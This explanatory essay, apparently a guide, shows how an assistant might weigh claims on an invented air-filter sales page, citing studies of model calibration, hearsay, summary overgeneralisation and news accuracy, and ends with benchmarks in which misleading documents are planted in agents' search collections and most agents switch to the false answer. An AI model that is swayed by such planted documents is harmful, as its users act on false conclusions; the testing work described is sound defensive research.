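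People seem to trust a claim too much when it appears near true ones. In two survey experiments on sustainability, participants believed a false claim more when a true one came before it, which psychologists call the half-truth effect. Fernhill's page also puts its two accurate statements first. A broader version is the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgements of separate qualities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test of it for language models. A model rates one quality of an asset on a seven-point scale, with or without a favourable or unfavourable description of an unrelated quality. Any shift towards the description counts as bias. But statements by the same author are slightly related, so a small shift in confidence, such as the one from 27% to 28%, is correct.

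### Counting one doubt twice

The calculation already includes Fernhill's motive, which is one reason the chance of publishing a false claim is as high as 60%. An assistant that reaches 27% and then halves it "because Fernhill is a seller" counts the same doubt twice. The resulting 14% is also below the prior of 20%, so it treats Fernhill's claim as evidence against itself. Under the model of paid advice, that is justified only when an adviser profits from the listener's loss.

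A similar mistake is to count Fernhill's sales motive twice, by lowering both the prior and the likelihood ratio because of it. The prior should reflect what the assistant knows about filters and absences, whoever is making the claim.

Unreliability and motive can also be separate reasons to doubt a source. Fernhill might misread attendance records through incompetence, and it might publish only its best results to increase sales. Both make a false claim more likely to appear, so they belong in the same input. The assistant can account for both by asking how likely Fernhill would be to publish the claim if it were false, for any reason.

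Ashkinaze and colleagues tried a Bayesian prompt that omits this question. They told a model to treat the source's reliability as the strength of the evidence, and to update "significantly", "moderately" or "minimally" to match. But a generally reliable company may still be quick to publish a flattering figure about its own product, and in that case its statement is weak evidence.

### Counting linked evidence as independent

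Suppose Fernhill named three schools where absences had fallen. If the schools are in the same town and the figures cover the same mild winter, one cause could explain all three declines, so they are weaker evidence than three independent declines would be.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much less for a simple case. One source makes three reports about a yes-or-no question, each with a 65% chance of being right. The paper varies the correlation between the reports' errors from 0 (independent) to 1 (all three always right or wrong together). The second column of the table gives its results for three reports that agree, and the third shows how those reports would change confidence in a claim that starts at 50%.

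| Correlation | Worth, in independent reports | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% |

Even a modest correlation between reports removes much of the value of the extra ones. At a correlation of 0.3, the second and third reports together add only as much evidence as 0.7 of an independent report.

Shao and colleagues then gave such problems to four commercial models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the exact answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level, and counted three perfectly correlated reports as 2.9 independent ones. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the prior. Every prompt included the correlation, the reliability and which reports shared a source. The two strongest models can evidently do the calculation with this information, but a web search doesn't provide it.

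A common remedy is to tell a model to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction perfectly, and their typical error rose from almost nothing to about 21 percentage points because they discarded good evidence. The instruction hurt Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates when the reports were independent and helped when they were perfectly correlated. The rule works for ten copies of a press release but not for three separate tests run by one laboratory.

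An assistant can also count its own opinion as new evidence, for instance if it saves a summary of Fernhill's page and later reads the summary as a second source. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, using two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, that they had trained on similar problems. They added a report that only quoted the model's latest answer, eight times in a row. The prompts stated where every report came from, so the model's probability estimate should not have changed, but it moved by an average of about 1 on the log-odds scale, roughly the difference between 50% and 73%. The researchers also trained other copies of the same two models to keep an answer steady when a report was only relayed and to update it consistently when a report was new. These copies drifted about 90% less and responded to new evidence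 about as accurately or better.

The assistant can also make errors by treating linked claims as unrelated. Suppose it gives a 50% chance that absences at Fernhill's schools fell by 30%, and a 27% chance that the filter cuts absences. Multiplying these gives a 14% chance that both are true, but that is correct only if the claims are unrelated. A fall that large is more likely if the filter works. If a working filter would make the fall 80% likely, the chance that both claims are true is 0.27 × 0.80, or 22%.

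### Invented inputs and false precision

Nobody measured the 20%, 90% or 60%, so the calculation can make a guess look scientific, especially if the answer is reported as 27.3%. The inputs are too rough to support anything more precise than "about one in four", and a range is better.

If the prior is between 10% and 30% and the likelihood ratio of Fernhill's assertion is between 1.1 and 3, the posterior is between 11% and 56%. For the disinterested evaluator, with the same priors and a ratio between 4 and 16, it is between 31% and 87%. These ranges are wide and overlap, but for any given prior, the evaluator's report leaves the claim more probable than Fernhill's assertion does, because the evaluator's lowest ratio (4) is above Fernhill's highest (3).

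The assistant can also work backwards from the decision. Suppose a school will buy the filter only if the claim is more likely than not. With a prior of 20%, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio above 4. If Fernhill would publish a true claim 90% of the time, the ratio is above 4 only if Fernhill would publish a false one less than 22.5% of the time. Even without an exact figure, the school can doubt that a seller would publish false claims so rarely.

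A reader who writes down no numbers still has to decide how far to trust Fernhill, but nobody else can see or correct the assumptions behind that decision. The sceptic is right that someone who wants a particular answer can choose inputs that produce it, so the assistant should settle the inputs before it calculates. The sceptic is also right that the assistant should say it doesn't know if the plausible priors run from almost zero to well over half.

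### How language models respond to hearsay

Models distinguish only slightly between a fact and someone's statement. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models short descriptions of everyday scenes and asked how likely a further statement about each scene was. Jhang then added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely, beginning with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The study covered 15 configurations, each a model run in a particular way.

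The new sentence moved the models' estimates in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average when it was presented as fact. Introducing it with "Someone said that" reduced this shift by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. In the other two, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Hearsay also increased the share of estimates that moved in the wrong direction, from 9% to 12% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 8% to 13% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one example, the small model Gemma 4 26B gave a probability of 80% to a statement about two college football players in the middle of a game. The estimate fell to 0% when the prompt stated as fact that the players were all 10 years old, but rose to 100% when the prompt attributed this to "someone". Jhang suggests that the model dismissed the remark as incompatible with college football, but that wouldn't explain why the estimate rose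 instead of staying at 80%.

Jhang offers two general explanations. People sometimes say "someone said" to hint that they don't believe the claim, and models may have learned to treat the phrase as a sign of doubt. Alternatively, a model may start to reason about the conversation instead of what the person said. Some reversals are probably noise, since Jhang asked for the estimates before and after the new sentence in separate conversations, and small models gave noticeably different answers to the same question.

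The study can't show whether the models discounted hearsay enough, because the test items specify only which way an estimate should move, not how far. It also used only one wording for hearsay, which attributed the claim to an anonymous "someone" who, unlike a company selling filters, has no financial interest in it. Still, an assistant should write "Fernhill reports that absences fell" in its notes rather than "absences fell", because the second wording tends to shift estimates more.

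To get a range from a model, Jhang also tested asking for five estimates with weights and taking the weighted average. This produced fewer extreme answers (5% or below, or 95% or above) in all 15 configurations. GPT-6.1 Sol's share of extreme answers fell from 25% to 14%, and its response to evidence weakened only slightly, from 25.3 points to 22.8. The response of OLMo 2 7B, a small model, fell from 20 points to 6. An assistant should therefore use this method only with a model that still responds to evidence when it gives several estimates.

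### How much evidence is behind a probability

Two people can give the same probability but need very different amounts of evidence to change their minds. Suppose one has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and the other has seen 20 heads in 40. If both began with no idea how the coin was biased, both now put the chance of heads at 50%. After they watch 16 more tosses, 12 of them heads, the first person's estimate rises to 70% and the second's to 57%.

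In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the content of a belief, which is the current estimate, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that estimate is worth. They gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a written-out record of 64 tosses or a summary of the counts. They then added 16 new tosses and calculated the weight from how far each estimate moved. The weight should have been 64 in both cases, but it ranged from 20 to 53 for the record and from 9 to 151 for the summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

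Writing out their reasoning solved the problem for the three models that the researchers tested this way. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, which gave weights of 58 to 67. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave the summary and the record each a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the record.

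In another test, a source stated the coin's chance of landing heads, and the prompt gave the source's past accuracy as either 95% or 55%. A sensible reader would discount the less accurate source from the start and drop its figure once the tosses contradicted it. Only one of six models, Qwen3-32B, did both.

The distinction between content and weight matters for Fernhill's page too, although studies of school absences are much more complicated than coin tosses. One good trial should change a confidence of 27% a great deal if it came from a rough prior and a seller's word, but hardly at all if it came from several careful trials. An assistant that saves only "27%" can't tell these cases apart later, so it should also note what evidence it had, such as "no trials found, one unsourced company figure".

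### Confidence in Fernhill's claims

The table gives a plausible confidence range for each main claim on the invented page and the evidence that would change it most. The ranges are also invented.

| | Claim | Confidence | Most useful new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2b | The filter removed 95% of fine particles in the chamber. | Above 95% | A repeat of the test |
| 3b | Absences at schools with the filter fell by 30%. | 30% to 70% | Attendance records |
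| | The filter cuts absences by at least a tenth. | 10% to 55% | A trial with comparison schools |
| A | The filter removes about 95% of fine particles from a classroom in use. | Below 10% | Measurements in occupied classrooms |
| B | The filter caused absences to fall by 30%. | 2% to 15% | Attendance records from schools with and without the filter |
| C | Pupils will learn more if their school buys the filter. | 15% to 60% | A trial that measures learning |

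Claim B has to be less probable than claim 3b, because it requires both that absences fell by 30% and that the filter, rather than something else, caused the fall. It is also less probable than the claim about a tenth, since it requires a much larger effect. Fernhill's fourth statement isn't assigned a probability, because it can't be checked as written.

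## Reporting the result to the user

A head teacher who asks "Would this filter reduce absences at our school?" wants an answer in a few paragraphs, not a table of the assistant's confidence in each of Fernhill's claims. That answer still has to distinguish the sound laboratory result from the absence figure, which has no evidence behind it.

### A poor answer and a good one

An assistant could easily write this about the invented page:

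> Fernhill's filter removes 95% of fine particles and cuts absences by 30%. Research shows that cleaner air improves test scores. But companies have an incentive to promote their products, some claims may be exaggerated, and results may vary. It's best to do your own research before buying.

The first sentence doesn't mention the sealed chamber and presents Fernhill's unsourced figure as a fact about what the filter does. The second presents an association as a cause. The warnings that follow apply equally to everything, so the head teacher can't tell that one figure comes from a laboratory and the other has no source.

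A good answer starts with the question. It then covers the following, as far as each matters to the decision:

- what is established, and who established it
- what the document only asserts
- what it leaves out that could change the decision
- what the source gains, stated once and neutrally
- what evidence would settle the remaining doubt

For example:

> There is no good evidence that this filter would reduce absences at your school. Fernhill, which sells the filter, says that absences fell by 30% at schools that installed it, but it names no schools, gives no source and makes no comparison with schools that had no filter. A search found no attendance records. The laboratory result is sound. An independent laboratory measured 95% removal of fine particles in a sealed chamber. The figure would probably be lower in a classroom with people going in and out, and a search found no test in such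 a classroom. Published studies link fine-particle pollution to lower test scores, but they didn't test this filter. Fernhill's page gives no price. Before ordering, you could ask Fernhill which schools the 30% figure comes from, then ask those schools for their attendance records and compare them with records from similar schools nearby.

The answer can explain Fernhill's motive just by saying that it sells the filter. Saying that Fernhill "has every reason to exaggerate" would suggest dishonesty without evidence, and repeating the motive beside each claim would encourage the head teacher to discount the laboratory result too.

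If the head teacher wants only two sentences:

> An independent laboratory found that the filter removed 95% of fine particles in a sealed chamber, but Fernhill gives no evidence for its claim that absences fell by 30%. Before you order, I suggest asking Fernhill which schools that figure comes from and requesting their attendance records.

The short form leaves out the test-score research and the price. It keeps the words "in a sealed chamber" because without them the sentence would be wrong.

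### Attribution and how summaries lose it

"Fernhill says that absences fell" is an attribution, and "absences fell" is an assertion. With the second, the assistant vouches for the figure itself.

When the assistant reports what a source states, "says" and "reports" are safer verbs than "found", "showed" and "revealed", which suggest that the statement is true, or "claims", which can suggest that it isn't. The assistant should also name whoever is in the best position to know. Once the assistant has read the laboratory's report, "the laboratory measured 95%" is more accurate than "Fernhill says its filter removed 95%", which makes a good result sound doubtful.

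Attributions disappear easily when someone shortens a text:

1. Fernhill says that absences fell by 30% at schools that installed its filter.
2. Schools with Fernhill's filter saw absences fall by 30%.
3. Fernhill's filter cuts absences by 30%.

The second sentence no longer shows that the figure rests only on Fernhill's claim, and the third adds a cause and extends the result to every school, though each looks like a shorter, tidier version of the one before.

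A link at the end of the sentence doesn't replace the missing words. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click on links, and people may well click less often than they say.

### Two studies of AI summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often conclusions become broader when models summarise research. They collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from general science journals and half from medical ones, and 600 were of full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of these things:

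- described a whole category without saying how many of its members it covered, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- put a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people studied
- recommended an action

One abstract reported that two particular weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B summarised this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", leaving out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

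Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries did, depending on the request.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

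Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model that received this request except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test the explanation. They also suggest that developers instruct a model to report results in the past tense and lower its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

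The researchers also compared three of the models with experts who had summarised the same 100 medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. The models' odds of including them were 4.85 times the experts', which the paper's abstract describes as "nearly five times more likely". When an outcome is common, an odds ratio is larger than the ratio of the percentages. For example, Llama 3.3's odds were about 39 times those of the original abstracts, but the table shows a rise from 20% to 89%, which is about four and a half times. The comparison with experts also left out the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the originals.

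Some of these changes wouldn't mislead anyone. The researchers counted changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" as a generalisation, and they didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. The models are also old, and OpenAI has retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, according to its *Model Release Notes*. But most of the newer models in the study did worse than the older ones, so it isn't safe to assume that later, more capable models have solved the problem.

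In a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. The study, by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, extended an earlier one by the BBC.

The EBU found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of answers. In some cases, an assistant attributed a false claim to a broadcaster that hadn't made it. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and each of the other three assistants had them in less than 25%. If all four gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%, so the overall figure is a poor guide to any one assistant. Some answers also presented opinion or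 satire as fact, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

The project partly repeated the BBC's study from February 2025. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement.

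The broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the EBU is pressing regulators to act. That is a reason to check how the journalists graded the answers, but it doesn't make the findings wrong.

### Putting confidence into words

In 1951, American intelligence analysts described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant about a 65% chance. His colleagues had agreed on the phrase, but when he asked them what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

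Later research found the same problem among ordinary readers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries what such phrases meant to them. People generally gave probabilities much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning.

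Some writers avoid numbers because they fear that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words instead of as a numerical range.

An assistant can therefore state its doubt in ordinary words, give the reason, and add a rough number if the decision depends on it. The table applies this to the invented page.

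| What the assistant has concluded | Clear wording | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The filter removed 95% of particles in the chamber (above 95% confidence). | "The laboratory measured 95% removal in a sealed chamber." | "Testing appears to suggest that the filter may remove particles." |
| The filter cuts absences by at least a tenth (10% to 55%). | "It might reduce absences, but the only evidence is Fernhill's unsourced figure." | "The effect on absences is unclear." |
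| The filter removes about 95% of particles in a classroom in use (below 10%). | "Expect less than 95% in a classroom, because open doors and windows let particles in." | "Results may vary." |

"Unclear" is a poor choice because it could mean that good studies disagree or that nobody has done a good study. The head teacher would need to respond differently in each case.

### What models know and what users think they know

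Even a model that estimates its own accuracy well may fail to convey that estimate to users. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What large language models know and what people think they know* by showing people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asking how likely the answer was to be correct. They compared people's estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer.

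People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. They were also worse than the model's internal confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence.

Given the finding about length, an assistant that fully describes how it checked a dozen claims could make the head teacher trust every verdict more, including the weak ones. It is better to give the short answer and offer the details.

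Matching words to internal confidence helps only if that confidence is well calibrated, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. But *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a "confidence problem" in chatbots. In Jhang's study, small models' estimates also changed from one conversation to the next. An assistant can check for this by judging a claim several times from the same evidence. If the verdict changes, the assistant shouldn't sound certain, but even a stable verdict can be wrong.

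### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in its public Model Spec. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes its five organising values, including honesty and transparency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. The quotations below come from an earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025).

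That version counts deliberately withholding "information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth" as a lie of omission. It says models should express uncertainty whenever this "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". It ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and giving no answer above giving a hedged wrong one. On disputed topics, it says models should give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how much evidence supports it.

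OpenAI also tells models not to express uncertainty in percentages unless a user or developer asks. This keeps conversation natural, but users then get the kind of phrases that Kent's colleagues interpreted in very different ways. An assistant can avoid much of this problem by giving its reasons.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also rules out false impressions that a model intentionally creates through "technically true statements or selective framings". It asks Claude to be "calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning", and to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It says Claude should offer balanced information on contested political questions by default, but that this doesn't license "false balance".

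Models don't always meet the targets these documents set. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts and found that compliance with the Model Spec ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers, which may have raised its own score. OpenAI changed the Model Spec again in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

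### False balance, blanket hedging and lecturing

An assistant that is trying to be fair can mislead the user by describing a debate that doesn't exist, as in "Some say the filter reduces absences, while others are sceptical." Fernhill has published a number without evidence, and nobody has published anything on the other side, so presenting two camps makes the number look better supported than it is. It would be just as misleading to call the laboratory result disputed because a rival company might object to it.

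If an assistant puts "may" or "reportedly" in every sentence, it protects itself from being wrong, but the user can't tell which claims deserve doubt. In one example from OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The preferred answer gives the reported reasons and mentions that neither company has confirmed them. OpenAI rejects both a confident explanation and an answer that dismisses everything as speculation.

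Lecturing means telling the head teacher about corporate greed or the importance of critical thinking when the question was about a filter. It leaves less room for the evidence and assumes the head teacher hasn't noticed the order form. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user insists that the Earth is flat. The model states the scientific consensus and adds that it isn't there to persuade. Similarly, if the head teacher hears that the absence figure has no source and still wants the filter, perhaps because the classrooms are dusty, the assistant should help with the order without repeating the warning.

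### When the user asks only for a summary

Suppose the head teacher pastes in the page and writes "Summarise this in three sentences." People disagree about whether the assistant should comment on the quality of the claims.

The best case for leaving the claims alone is that a summary reports what a text contains. The head teacher may already doubt the figure, or may want the page for a lesson on advertising. If the assistant quietly softens the claims or mixes in its own opinions, the reader can no longer tell what Fernhill wrote. The assistant might also be mistaken, and if it used the same flawed judgement to annotate everything its users read, its errors would spread widely. Peters and Chin-Yee judge a summary against the text, and treat any broadening of it as a fault when the user has asked only for a summary.

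The best argument for a warning is that people use summaries to decide what to do. If a human assistant knew that a figure was false and handed over a summary without mentioning it, most employers would be annoyed to find out later. The head teacher may never read the original page. A one-sentence warning takes a few seconds to read and is easy to ignore, while a school that relies on a false figure could waste a large part of its budget. *Pushback in a Haystack* found that models already object less often when nobody has asked them to verify anything.

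The disagreement is mostly about what the user expects from a summary, which an assistant often can't know. It has several options between a bare summary and a critique.

| Option | Example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute the claim within the summary | "Fernhill says, without giving a source, that absences fell by 30%." | Almost always |
| Offer to check | "The absence figure has no source. Would you like me to look for evidence?" | When the assistant hasn't checked an important claim |
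| Add a separate note below the summary | "Note: attendance records from these schools show no fall." | When good evidence contradicts an important claim |
| Ask about the purpose | "Is this for a purchasing decision?" | When a mistake would be costly and the purpose is unclear |

Attribution resolves most of the conflict. Fernhill's page gives no source for the figure, so a summary that mentions this is more faithful to the text.

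Claims that the assistant knows to be false are harder to handle, and a separate note is the best compromise because it warns the user and leaves the summary intact. The 2025 Model Spec takes this approach to code. When a user in a chat asks for a small formatting change to code that contains a bug, OpenAI wants the model to make only that change and mention the bug underneath. If the output goes straight into another program, the model should leave out the mention of the bug. A developer whose tool automatically summarises sales pages could keep the warning by giving it its own field.

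The assistant should add the note only to claims that good evidence contradicts and that the user might act on. If it added one to every unsupported statement, users would soon stop reading them. On the invented page, the 30% figure is unsupported but not contradicted, so the attribution is enough. If attendance records showed no fall, the assistant should add the note. If the head teacher asks for a summary without comments, the assistant should leave out the note but keep the words "Fernhill says".

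The same request might come from someone at Fernhill who wants to turn the page into a leaflet. That person knows the claims are Fernhill's and doesn't need "Fernhill says" in every sentence. But they would probably want to know before printing the leaflet that the absence figure needs a source.

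## Testing whether a model reads this way

One good answer about the Fernhill page doesn't show that a model reads persuasive documents well. A model could get the laboratory result right by believing everything, or rightly question the absence figure by doubting everything, so a useful test has to catch both faults.

### Writing the test documents

The tester writes short persuasive documents about invented companies and gives the model a folder of records with each one. A claim is true if the records confirm it, false if they contradict it, and unsupported if they don't cover it. For example, the tester could add the false claim "The laboratory ran the filter for a month" to the invented Fernhill page and include a laboratory report that gives the running time as three hours.

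The tester then makes copies that each differ from the original in one respect.

| What changes | Example | How a careful reader's beliefs should change |
|---|---|---|
| Named source | A public health agency publishes the page instead of Fernhill. | The absence figure becomes more credible. Claims that the records settle stay the same. |
| Stake | Fernhill gives its filters away instead of selling them. | As above |
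| Framing | "Removed 95%" becomes "left only 5% behind". | No change |
| Share of true facts | The page gains four accurate statements about pollution. | False claims that the records contradict stay as improbable as before. |

A model that ignores the source also fails, because some claims rest only on the source's word. If the tester states how accurate a source is, Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much the model's belief should change. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a test of this kind with four-option questions. A source that is right 25% of the time is only guessing, so its answer should not change the model's belief. If a source is never right, the model should rule out whatever answer it gives. The two models in the test moved towards the source's answer in both cases.

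Some of the documents must be honest ones by authors with something to gain, such as a Fernhill page on which every claim is true and the price is easy to find. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by distrusting every seller.

Other pairs can test for favouritism. One version of an invented study might find that the chatbot made by the model's own developer makes fewer errors than a rival's, while the other version swaps the two names. Similarly, one campaign brief might argue for a tax cut and another for a tax rise, with equally good evidence. A fair model should judge both versions in a pair alike. Models have already learned about real companies and parties in training, so the tester should ask only about claims that the records settle.

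### Measures for two invented models

Suppose two models read a version of the Fernhill page with extra claims and give each claim a verdict and a probability of being true. The results are invented.

| Claim | Status | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies link fine-particle pollution to lower test scores. | True | True, 90% | Unsupported, 50% |
| The filter removed 95% of fine particles in the chamber. | True | True, 90% | Unsupported, 50% |
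| The laboratory ran the filter for a month. | False | True, 70% | False, 10% |
| The filter uses less power than a desk lamp. | False | False, 10% | False, 10% |
| Absences fell by 30%. | Unsupported | True, 80% | Unsupported, 30% |
| Most teachers notice cleaner air within a week. | Unsupported | Unsupported, 50% | Unsupported, 30% |

Both models get four of the six verdicts right. They also have the same Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The score excludes the unsupported claims because the records don't show whether they are true.

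- Model X: (0.1² + 0.1² + 0.7² + 0.1²) ÷ 4 = 0.13
- Model Y: (0.5² + 0.5² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ÷ 4 = 0.13

Only the more specific measures reveal that the models have opposite faults.

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on true claims | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy on false claims | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy on unsupported claims | 50% | 100% |
| Belief in the false claim about the month, before and after the tester adds true facts | 30%, then 70% | 5%, then 10% |
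| Belief in the true claim about the chamber, before and after the page reveals that Fernhill sells the filter | 95%, then 90% | 90%, then 50% |
| Important omissions caught | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Harmless omissions flagged | 0 | 6 |

The records settle the claims about the month and the chamber, so neither belief should have changed. The true facts around the false claim raised Model X's belief in it by 40 points, while the seller's motive lowered Model Y's belief in the true claim by 40 points.

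To score omissions, the tester lists in advance the missing facts that could change a school's decision, which in this case are the price, comparison schools, rival filters and a classroom test. The tester also counts how many harmless omissions the model flags, such as the colour of the casing, because a model that flagged every omission would catch all the important ones.

### The SMeL Test

The Synthetic Media Literacy Test, from *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), measures whether models ignore untrustworthy sources. The researchers had GPT-4o write documents in the style of seven sources: Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site and unattributed conspiracy texts. The documents describe 600 invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. Each document has a web address that shows its supposed source, and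 the researchers mixed in unrelated web pages.

The test has three tasks:

- **Ignoring dubious sources:** One untrustworthy document contains the answer to a factual question, such as an agency's budget. The model should say that it doesn't know.
- **Resolving contradictions:** A reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different answers. The model should give the reliable one.
- **Active filtering:** The model writes a summary from a reliable and an unreliable document that contain different facts. It should leave out the unreliable document's fact.

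The table gives average error rates. The last column covers only 4chan and the unattributed texts.

| Model | Ignoring dubious sources | Resolving contradictions | Active filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 9% | 8% |
| o3-mini | 99% | 4% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 97% | 4% | 28% |
| o3 | 100% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 | 93% | 20% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 30% | 39% |
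| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 32% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 30% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 23% | 60% |

Models that reasoned before answering were much better at resolving contradictions. The larger Llama and Gemma models did little or no better than the smaller ones. All the models could identify the more trustworthy sources when asked, but they often didn't apply that judgment. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning called fan fiction "not a factual source", but its summary still included a grant programme from the fan fiction.

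The first task may make models look more gullible than they are. They were told to "discard those that are less trustworthy", but only one document was relevant, so they had nothing to compare it with. The second task counts "I don't know" as an error, which can make a cautious model look gullible. Ahdritz and Kleiman also ran it on 413 pairs of real news articles, each with one article from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, after inserting a contradictory detail such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate was 24%, but it declined to answer 22% of the time, so it rarely repeated the unreliable site's version.

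The order of the documents also mattered. Llama 3.3 70B did better when the reliable document came first, and GPT-4o did better when it came last. The difference was about 20 points for some pairs of sources, so a tester should shuffle the order. Nobody appears to have published SMeL results for newer models.

### Research agents given misleading documents

Tests from 2026 use newer models and longer tasks. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes 100 questions that an agent can answer only by searching a collection for records and combining them. One question is which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agents answered every question twice, once with an extra document in the collection and once without it. The extra document gave a wrong answer, as a trade review would if it named a different supplier.

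| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Initially correct answers that switched to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |

The false document seems to have made GPT-5.4 stop searching sooner, since its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5. The share of GPT-5.4's answers that switched fell from 84% to 54% when the false answer was presented as an anonymous forum post, but barely changed (83%) when it was presented as an official audit report.

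*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write long reports. A single misleading document raised the share of reports that endorsed its false conclusion from 0% to 55%, averaged over six combinations of software and model. The researchers then varied one feature at a time. With three misleading documents, the share was 61% when they looked like research papers and 38% when they looked like social media posts. Timing had a larger effect, as misleading documents succeeded 41% of the time when they arrived before the research began and 86% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report.

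In both studies, the main test added only false documents. An agent that ignored all trade reviews would get the DRNoise question about suppliers right. One variation of DRNoise added a true report but kept the false document. So these tests show that agents are gullible, but can't show whether a supposed fix also makes them reject true documents.

### What the existing tests leave out

None of the main benchmarks asks for a separate verdict on every claim in a persuasive document that mixes true, false and unsupported ones.

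| Test | What it measures | Main gap for a page like Fernhill's |
|---|---|---|
| Ahdritz and Kleiman's SMeL Test | Choosing between reliable and unreliable documents | Each test turns on one or two facts |
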